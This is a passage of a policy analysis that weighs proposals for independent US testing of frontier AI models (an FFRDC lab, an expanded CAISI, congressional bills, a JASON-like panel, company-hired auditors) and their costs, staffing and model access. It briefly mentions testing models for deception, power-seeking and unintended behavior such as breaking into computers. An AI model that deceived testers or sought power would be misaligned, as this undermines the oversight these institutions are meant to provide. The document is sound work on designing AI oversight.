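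A smaller version of the laboratory, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the department's cybersecurity center. It could not do all of the full laboratory's work, but it could start sooner and show whether a larger center would be worth funding. The Federation of American Scientists gives no budget for the full laboratory but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year.

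The laboratory would depend on the Commerce Department and Congress for money and on developers for unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists hopes it could help companies agree on how to test new models for security problems, but does not propose letting it demand models. The laboratory could still test anything on sale or free to download, as RAND and GAO have done.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks existing centers could not do this work because the Software Engineering Institute works on defense, Commerce's own center is limited to cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI to speed up science. It accepts that companies study some of the same questions, but thinks the government needs experts who act in the public interest.

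This argument is right about the centers' official purposes but somewhat understates what they can do. Los Alamos has tested GPT-4o on biology, and the NNSA and its laboratories have worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks. Commerce could also try to widen the purpose of its cybersecurity center. That might not save much time, because the older text of the regulation sets the same conditions for changing a center's basic purpose as for creating a new center.

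| Legal requirement | How the Federation of American Scientists would meet it |
|---|---|
| No existing source can meet the need effectively | Point to the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives Commerce, which other centers, companies and universities only partly cover |
| The government has enough expertise to judge the center's work | Have CAISI evaluate it |
| Support stays reasonably steady | Ask Congress for continuing appropriations if necessary |
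| The operator is separate and free of organizational conflicts of interest | Choose a suitable nonprofit or university, possibly a nonprofit that specializes in measuring AI |
| The public gets notice | Publish at least three notices over 90 days and send the plan to the White House procurement office for review |

The proposal is weakest on conflicts of interest. A nonprofit that measures AI may already depend on developers for early access to models, or on donors with strong views about AI. The Commerce Department would have to examine each candidate's sources of income and its agreements with developers before choosing one.

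A more serious objection is that Commerce also promotes American companies. The Federation of American Scientists even presents the laboratory as a way to support the administration's AI agenda. If the laboratory found that a leading American model was easier to misuse than a Chinese one, buyers would want to know, but the finding would embarrass the department promoting the American model abroad.

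The Federation of American Scientists partly answers this concern by arguing that the United States cannot credibly lead on international standards without testing methods that others trust, so an honest laboratory would help exports in the long run. That is probably true, but an official trying to finish a trade deal this month may not care about the long run. The organization proposes the freedom to publish mainly to attract researchers, but this freedom would protect the laboratory better if the sponsoring agreement guaranteed it.

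### A larger version of CAISI

Another plan would keep the work in the civil service. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+". It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI's funding in mid-2025 was $10 million a year.

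CAISI+ would test models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deceiving people or seeking power, and would fund research on how to control AI. It would also have an emergency role that no FFRDC has. Its director would be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior officials.

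Some tests require a model's weights, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The fellow therefore wants a highly secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks, and concedes that CAISI+ could do much less without one. CAISI+ would at first rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The White House would study whether existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, could give the government access, and tell Congress what new powers might be needed.

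Congress would provide the money. If it provided too little, the fellow suggests that a new foundation attached to NIST might make up some of the difference. The foundation would raise philanthropic and private money, which could raise the same questions about donors that RAND faced. Gifts from AI developers would be worse, because the developers would be helping to pay for tests of their own models.

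CAISI+ would have better outside checks than most FFRDCs. GAO would review it after three years, and the National Academies would separately study whether its science was sound. GAO's reviews of FFRDCs have mostly not assessed the soundness of their science.

The main weakness is that the director would work for the president, who might not want to hear that an American model was dangerous. Developers might also share less with a tester who could report a bad result directly to the White House. The outside reviews would help only after the fact. In the plan's favor, officials would find a warning from someone legally required to give it harder to ignore than a JASON report.

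The Federation of American Scientists presents the laboratory and a larger CAISI as complementary, with CAISI overseeing the laboratory, but the two would compete for many of the same experts and perhaps for the same appropriations.

### MITRE's federal frontier labs

MITRE (2025) made a different proposal when the White House asked for ideas about federal AI research. Its "federal frontier labs" would mainly build AI for the government, in partnership with companies that develop frontier models. The labs would adapt commercial models to government work and use federal data to train specialized ones for fields such as health care, defense and intelligence. University researchers would join them to look for alternatives to the transformer. MITRE does not specify a budget, staff size or sponsoring agency.

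MITRE also wants a network of "assurance labs" to test whether AI systems are reliable and secure enough for particular uses. Each would specialize in one sector and could work closely with the frontier labs.

MITRE could gain from this proposal, because it runs six FFRDCs and recommends that existing FFRDCs help bring government, companies and universities together. In the same document it calls itself free from "political or commercial pressures", although its income depends on federal agencies that answer to the president. The idea may still be a good one, because the government has data that companies lack. But an agency that likes it should get advice from someone who would not be a candidate to run the labs.

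The frontier labs would depend on agencies for money and data, and on their commercial partners for the best models. This would make them poor judges of those partners. If a lab had spent two years adapting a company's model for military hospitals, its staff would be reluctant to report that the model was unsafe, and the company could end the partnership if they did. The assurance labs could partly solve this problem if they had their own staff, budgets and managers. MITRE instead suggests integrating them with the frontier labs to strengthen collaboration, which would make it harder to keep the testers separate.

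### Bills to do the testing inside government

Members of Congress have mostly tried to strengthen the government's own testers instead of creating an FFRDC. Two bills would write CAISI into law so that a future administration could not simply close it, and a third would start a program at the Energy Department.

| Bill | Who would do the testing | How they would get models | Latest known status |
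|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation | Voluntary agreements with developers | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| S. 3952 | CAISI | Public information and whatever companies volunteer | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 |
| S. 2938 | A new Energy Department program | Developers would have to provide them | No apparent Senate action since September 2025 |

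Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. Congress, 2026) on June 18, 2026, with support from both parties. A week later, a House committee voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House. As of August, the bill-tracking site Modern Action had recorded no further action.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte himself called this "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 on how many technical experts the center could hire under special rules.

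The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center's director publish evaluations, but would protect companies by barring the release of any information from a developer without that developer's consent. The text does not clearly settle whether this restriction covers the center's test results. If the center tested an unreleased model and found that its safeguards failed, the director might regard the result as the center's own finding, while the developer might argue that publishing it would reveal confidential information.

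The House bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using such information to regulate the developer's related activities. The argument for these promises is that companies could otherwise refuse to take part, which is reasonable while testing is voluntary. But the government could then learn of a serious danger from a test and be unable to use the finding to make a rule.

In February, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would have CAISI help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI. CAISI would consult a consortium of companies, academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups at least every three months, but would get no new enforcement powers.

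The Senate bill would allow only CAISI and the company itself to access a company's confidential material. Read literally, this would stop CAISI from showing the material to the nuclear weapons laboratories, even if only their staff could tell whether a model had revealed a secret. It could also prevent CAISI from sharing the material with an outside center such as the proposed National AI Laboratory. Congress could fix this by letting CAISI share material with named centers that accept the same duty of confidentiality.

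Under both CAISI bills, the testers would depend on Congress and the Commerce Department for money and on developers for access. CAISI's staff would work directly for Commerce, so the objection to the department as a sponsor is at least as strong here as for the proposed laboratory. H.R. 9363 would, however, let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a much tougher approach in S. 2938. According to an unofficial summary on Congress Docket, the bill would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join the Energy Department's program and, on request, provide the system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

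The Energy Department would run classified tests, use outside testers where feasible, and tell developers what risks it found. Developers would have to take part, but the summary mentions no rule against releasing a model that did badly. Within 360 days, the department would also send Congress a plan for overseeing advanced AI, and it could consider nationalization as an option. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

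Of the three proposals, only S. 2938 would let testers evaluate models without relying on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Department of Energy could also draw on laboratories that already know how to test models for nuclear risks. But the department would be advising Congress on whether to expand its own powers, which is a conflict of interest even if it takes no money from companies.

Collecting the weights of every leading American model in one program would give foreign spies a strong reason to try to steal them. The Department of Energy has long experience with secrets, but hard drives have gone missing at its Los Alamos laboratory. It might be safer for government testers to work on the developer's own computers, with full access to the model but no copy to take away. The developer could then watch the tests more easily, so the testers would need to keep their most sensitive questions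 for a government facility.

None of the three bills appears to have become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will die, although members can reintroduce it. Democrats will take the majority that month (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Both parties have supported writing CAISI into law, so that idea has a good chance of returning. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate AI safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

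### A panel like JASON

No detailed proposal for an American AI panel modeled on JASON seems to have been published. The closest official idea is a ten-person board to police AI safety. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was considering one, but he did not name any possible members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the president chose the members, the board would lack JASON's main protection and could resemble the Project Meridian committee.

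The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Anyone could be nominated through an open process, the UN Secretary-General would draw up a list, and an advisory council would approve it. Because the committee might know too little about AI companies' work, each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry.

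An American AI panel that followed JASON's rules would have several dozen members, mostly professors, who chose their own successors and worked on agencies' technical questions each summer. JASON's last main contract allowed up to $47 million of work over about five years, so the panel might cost around $9 million a year, less than half of what H.R. 9363 would authorize for CAISI.

Self-selection cannot supply the first members, so somebody has to choose them. If the founders invited the people they most wanted to work with, as JASON's did, the members might all have similar opinions about the dangers of AI. A university or scientific academy could instead pick a first group that included people who disagreed about those dangers, then let that group choose later members.

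The panel would depend on its sponsors for funding and for the questions it studies. JASON lost sponsors in 2002 and 2019, which is a good reason to give a new panel its own appropriation and a contract that no single office could cancel. Members would also have to disclose their shareholdings and consulting work.

Access to models would be the hardest problem for a panel modeled on JASON. A few dozen professors could not build a testing program in one summer, so they would probably review tests by CAISI, the federal laboratories or the developers. That could work well if the panel saw the raw results and could ask for more tests. But unlike the weapons laboratories whose evidence JASON reviewed in 1995, an AI developer could withhold its records or show only the favorable ones.

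The best argument against such a panel is that its members would know less about the newest models than the people who built them. Including a limited number of industry specialists, as the Oxford proposal suggests, would help, particularly if they could explain the evidence but not vote on the conclusions. The panel would still be better suited to checking an important claim than to testing every new model.

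### Auditors hired by the companies

The Trump administration has so far preferred to let companies hire their own outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, the president signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, such as breaking into other computers. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

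On December 3 the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31. They are supposed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore work for a month before the company settles the standards to be audited. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for finishing the audits.

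The auditors would depend on the companies for both money and access. An auditor hoping to be rehired would have a reason to be lenient, and the company could replace one that was not. The accord names no auditors and has no legal force (Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026)). The auditors would also report to company boards rather than advise the government, so officials might see only what the companies chose to show them.

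Some auditors are worried about the quality of AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argued that without rules, careful firms would lose business to careless ones. Both could benefit from strict rules, which could keep out cheaper competitors, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits. They are still right about the incentive, because a developer that wants only to say it has been audited has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

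The accord has some advantages over a new federal center. Companies can hire auditors within weeks, and may show them internal records they would not trust the government to keep private. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

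A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would fix some of the weaknesses. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI and give them sufficient access. The auditors would report to CAISI, which would get $300 million over three years. Critics objected mainly to a provision that would override state AI laws.

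Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organization is private and funded by the brokerage firms it polices, but a federal agency supervises it. Without such supervision, an AI version would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by one company, although no single company could dismiss it.

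Licensing would remove the least competent auditors, but each developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one. CAISI could prevent this by assigning the auditors and paying them from fees collected from all the developers. The auditors would then depend on CAISI for their next job, so they would have less reason to please the developers and more reason to please the government.

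## Whether a new center could hire the people, see the models and keep up

A new AI center or panel would need researchers who understand frontier models, money to pay them, models to study, and a way to finish its work before those models are out of date. Publicly available figures allow a rough estimate of how hard each would be to secure. Money is probably the easiest, and access to unreleased models the hardest.

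### What the researchers cost

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times that cap. The cap is somewhat lower than a senior official's pay rate, $228,000 this year, which the National Institutes of Health uses as its limit on salaries paid through grants (Torres, 2026, *Understanding the NIH Salary Cap for 2026*). A new PhD at an AI company therefore often gets around $400,000 a year, and a senior researcher $1 million or more.

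An FFRDC does not have to follow civil service pay scales, but the government limits how much of a contractor employee's pay it will reimburse. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) put the limit at $671,000 for 2025. Shire and Buchanan (2026) calculated in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* that it rose to $695,000 for 2026. The limit covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay, and auditors can reject pay below it that seems unreasonable for the job.

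A center could therefore charge the government the full market rate for a new PhD, but only about 70 percent of a senior researcher's $1 million. An agency head can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the agency needs. Without an exception, the center could still pay the full amount, but its parent would have to find the other $305,000 elsewhere. If the parent took that money from donors or commercial customers, those donors or customers would be helping to pay the people who assess AI models.

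Most centers probably pay far less than the limit. The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million a year comes to about $186,000 for each of its 700 staff. That covers buildings, computers and benefits as well as pay, so the average salary must be well below $186,000, although some researchers surely earn more.

### How many people a budget could support

Suppose a center pays each senior researcher $1 million a year and spends another $200,000 on that person's benefits, office and other costs. Each senior researcher works with four engineers or support staff, who cost $186,000 each, the average at the Software Engineering Institute. Each group of five then costs about $1.94 million a year, not including computing, which takes a tenth of the center's budget.

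| Annual budget | Whose budget it is | Senior researchers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI in fiscal 2026 | 5 | 19 |
| $20 million | CAISI under H.R. 9363 | 9 | 37 |
| $100 million | CAISI, by the estimate of the bill's sponsor | 46 | 185 |
| $130 million | Software Engineering Institute | 60 | 241 |

With the institute's budget, a center paying market rates would have about 300 people instead of 700. Sixty senior researchers would still be a strong group and could probably test every major American model. The government would not reimburse about $18 million of their pay unless the sponsor made exceptions.

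Lower pay for senior researchers would not proportionally increase the number the center could support, because the other staff would cost the same. The center could support 71 senior researchers if they accepted $695,000 each, and about 90 if they accepted $350,000.

The CAISI rows are only for comparison, since a civil service unit could not pay anyone $1 million. CAISI can hire more people for the same money, but it has to persuade each of them to give up more pay.

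### What Congress has been willing to spend

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that this is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million.

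The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would run from fiscal 2027 through 2032, Roll Call reported. The six-year total of $120 million would be less than the Software Engineering Institute spends in one year. At a House hearing in July 2026, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said CAISI needed "closer to $100 million a year".

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more money. He said the government had trouble recruiting people to test models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for CAISI. The company may well be sincere, but it would also benefit if a respected government tester found its models safe.

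CAISI has problems that money alone would not solve. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned too. As of early November CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its evaluations. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

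In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the change could bring CAISI more influence and funding.

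This turmoil would also make it harder to create an FFRDC at the Commerce Department, which would need CAISI's experts to judge the center's work. The department could probably still meet that requirement formally. But if CAISI's most experienced people leave, the department may have no one outside the new center who understands the subject.

### Whether freedom to publish makes up for lower pay

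The Federation of American Scientists argues that an FFRDC could attract people who want to choose important problems and publish what they find. It reports that many top industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite drastically lower salaries. It does not say how many, but the claim is believable because JASON's members have long accepted much less than they could earn consulting for companies.

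The center would have to offer these researchers freedom to publish but also promise to keep developers' secrets, so a researcher who spent a year testing unreleased models might have little she could publish. CAISI's recent silence suggests that a sponsor could also stop publication, even when the developer did not object.

A center could avoid part of this problem by having researchers develop their methods on models that anyone can download. They could publish that work in full, then use the same methods privately on unreleased models. This arrangement would satisfy researchers who mainly want to do science, but not those who want to warn the public about a particular model.

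### Borrowing staff from the companies

Kratsios told the committee that he wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Someone might leave an AI company for two years, test models for the government and then go back. An FFRDC or a panel could recruit the same way, but a center with 60 senior posts and two-year tours would have to fill 30 posts every year.

Rotating staff through the center would keep its expertise current. AI companies change their methods quickly, and a researcher who left one several years ago may not know how it trains models now. Also, many people who would not accept low pay for a whole career might accept it for two years.

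But rotation could easily bring back the conflict of interest that an outside center is supposed to avoid. A researcher who expects to return to her company has a reason to judge its models leniently, and she may hold shares she cannot yet sell. She may also go back knowing what her company's rivals are about to release.

A center could keep researchers who come from AI developers away from their own companies' models. This is workable. If they came in equal numbers from five developers, four-fifths of them would still be available for any one test. But they would then spend their time assessing their companies' competitors, and would have a reason to be too hard on them.

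A center could instead require recruits to sell their shares and to stay out of the industry for a year after leaving. A senior researcher could lose $1 million in pay that year, so few would agree unless the center compensated them. A cheaper compromise would be to let people on loan design tests and explain results, while permanent staff wrote the conclusions. The center should also publish each person's ties to companies, and no company should add to the pay of someone on loan.

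Ties to a company can also cause political trouble. Collin Burns, the director who lasted only days in April, had worked at Anthropic. According to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), sources told The Washington Post that officials pushed Burns out because of that job, while the administration was fighting with the company. If that is right, the administration was worried more about loyalty than about bias in testing, and the episode may discourage researchers who are considering a tour of duty.

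The Federation of American Scientists also wants staff to move often between the new center and CAISI. This would help each understand the other's work, but it would also weaken CAISI as a check on the center, because a CAISI official who hopes to work at the center has a reason to review it favorably.

### What testing costs

Testing AI models costs less than training them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a testing program needs "millions of dollars a year in compute". Under the assumptions in the table, a center with $130 million would have $13 million for computing, which should be enough for testing. CAISI would have only $1 million, so it would probably need to spend a larger share of its budget on computing and hire fewer people.

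Besides paying for computers, testers who want to know whether a model can do a job that takes an expert several days often pay experts to do the same job. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people try each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is a tenth of CAISI's annual budget for one set of tasks, not counting the cost of writing them.

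The cost also rises as models improve, because testers need longer tasks to find out what a model cannot do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the testing organization METR, estimated that the length of tasks that models complete successfully half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. If testers lengthened their tasks to match, the same exercise would cost at least $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole budget.

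Testers could slow that growth in costs by using fewer tasks, or by checking only whether models' work was correct instead of comparing models with people. Still, the argument that testing is cheap holds better for computing than for expert labor.

### How far models would move while the government set up a center

The Commerce Department took 17 months to set up its cybersecurity center. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that AI models can handle would double 4.7 times in that period, to about 26 times its starting length. If the trend held, the best public models would go from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take more than four months of work by the time a new center had a contract, and the center would still have to hire its staff.

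Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, got a slower rate from METR's data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which their developers do not let others download. The table shows how much longer the tasks would get at each rate.

| Delay | Example | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
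| 12 months | Time between one JASON summer study and the next | 10 times | 5 times |
| 17 months | Commerce's cybersecurity center | 26 times | 9 times |
| 24 months | The Federation of American Scientists' deadline for a National AI Laboratory | 100 times | 21 times |

METR's doubling time seems a fairly reliable description of its own tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put growth over 17 months at about 20 to 38 times. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

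It is less clear how well the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Real projects are messier than test tasks, so a 26-fold gain on METR's measure would not make models 26 times more useful.

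Even the slower rate would be a serious problem for a new center, because tests it wrote while waiting for its contract could become too easy before it used them. This is a reason to hire people who can write new tests quickly and to worry less about having a complete set on the first day. A panel that met only in the summer would need a way to update its findings during the year.

The regulation requires 90 days of public notice, which accounts for only about three of the 17 months. The other steps, such as choosing an operator and negotiating the agreement, have no fixed length, so a determined department could move faster. But a rushed choice of operator could leave the center with a conflict of interest for five years.

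The Commerce Department could also start with an existing center. The Defense Department's centers have many of the right engineers, but defense officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was well above the cap on staff-years, so some work had to wait until a later year. But Gallo notes that the cap does not apply to work they do for other agencies. Commerce could therefore pay Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute for AI tests without using up any of the Pentagon's staff-years. The usual conditions on outside work, including the Pentagon's approval, would still apply.

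### Three ways to see the models

A center could test unreleased models if the developer consented or a law required access. It could also study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Outsiders can get a close look at an AI company's work if the company consents. In October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, but that METR could tell readers when information had been removed and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

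METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason. METR's right to disclose the removals is a good safeguard that other testers should copy. But readers cannot check the conclusions themselves, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation.

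A federal center might do better for officials, though perhaps not for the public. Its staff could show the confidential evidence to officials with the right clearances if the developer agreed. Some developers might refuse, because an agency that tests their models could also have power over their business. Сизов reports that in June the Commerce Department used an export control order to effectively force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. The department lifted the order by the end of the month, after the Commerce Secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. A company that had been through this might hesitate to volunteer bad news to a center that Commerce sponsored.

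The same episode suggests that the government can put heavy pressure on a developer without a testing law. But that pressure depends on what officials want at the time. A law like the one Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed would be more predictable and would apply to every large developer. It would also stop a company from choosing the most lenient tester or refusing to be tested again after a bad result.

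Congress would have to decide when the duty to provide access began. Developers may use a model inside the company for months before they release it, so a law that covered only the weeks before release would miss the earlier use. Testers would also need to learn from the company's engineers which tools and instructions bring out the model's best performance. A center that received only the weights might underestimate what the model could do.

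A new center could use open-weight models without anyone's permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index of ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

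The gap also depends on the skill. Mozilla puts it at 4.4 months on METR's tasks, while Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A center that studied only open-weight models would therefore be weakest on one of the subjects where the government most needs advice.

Even so, a lag of three to seven months is much shorter than the time it takes to set up a center. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can, a small difference compared with how much task length might grow in 17 months. Researchers can run an open-weight model as often as they like, examine its internal workings, remove its safeguards and publish everything. Open-weight models may be the best choice for learning how such systems behave in general.

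Open-weight models are a poor substitute when an official has to decide about a particular closed model. The closed model's developer trained it differently and gave it different safeguards, so a flaw in an open-weight model such as Kimi may not exist in a closed one such as Claude. Testing a model after its weights are public is also too late to prevent its release, which can't be undone because anyone can keep a copy.

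| Route | What the center could study | Who could refuse | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Unreleased models and sometimes company records | The developer | The developer sets the terms |
| Law | Whatever Congress required | Nobody covered by the law | Congress has not passed one |
| Open weights | Any downloadable model, including its internal workings | Nobody | About three to seven months behind, and not the model that officials may be asking about |

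The lag also helps officials plan. If testers find that an unreleased closed model has a dangerous ability, the government may have only a few months before people can download a model with a similar ability. Persuading one company to delay its release would gain some time, but officials would need to use it to prepare defenses, such as fixing vulnerable software.

### Which limits are legal and which are technical

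Most of the obstacles to hiring and access are legal or financial. Congress could raise CAISI's budget, loosen civil service pay rules, permit a new defense center or require developers to provide their models. Agency heads can already make exceptions to the limit on reimbursing contractors' pay. A sponsor can write rules on staff members' shares and future jobs into its agreement with a center without waiting for others to act.

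Keeping up is more of a technical problem than a legal one. Tests designed for last year's models can be uninformative about this year's, and comparing a model with experts is expensive when the task takes them months. A law can't solve either problem. Even with legal access to the models, protecting their weights would be technically difficult. A center that held copies of several companies' models would need better security than most FFRDCs have had to provide.
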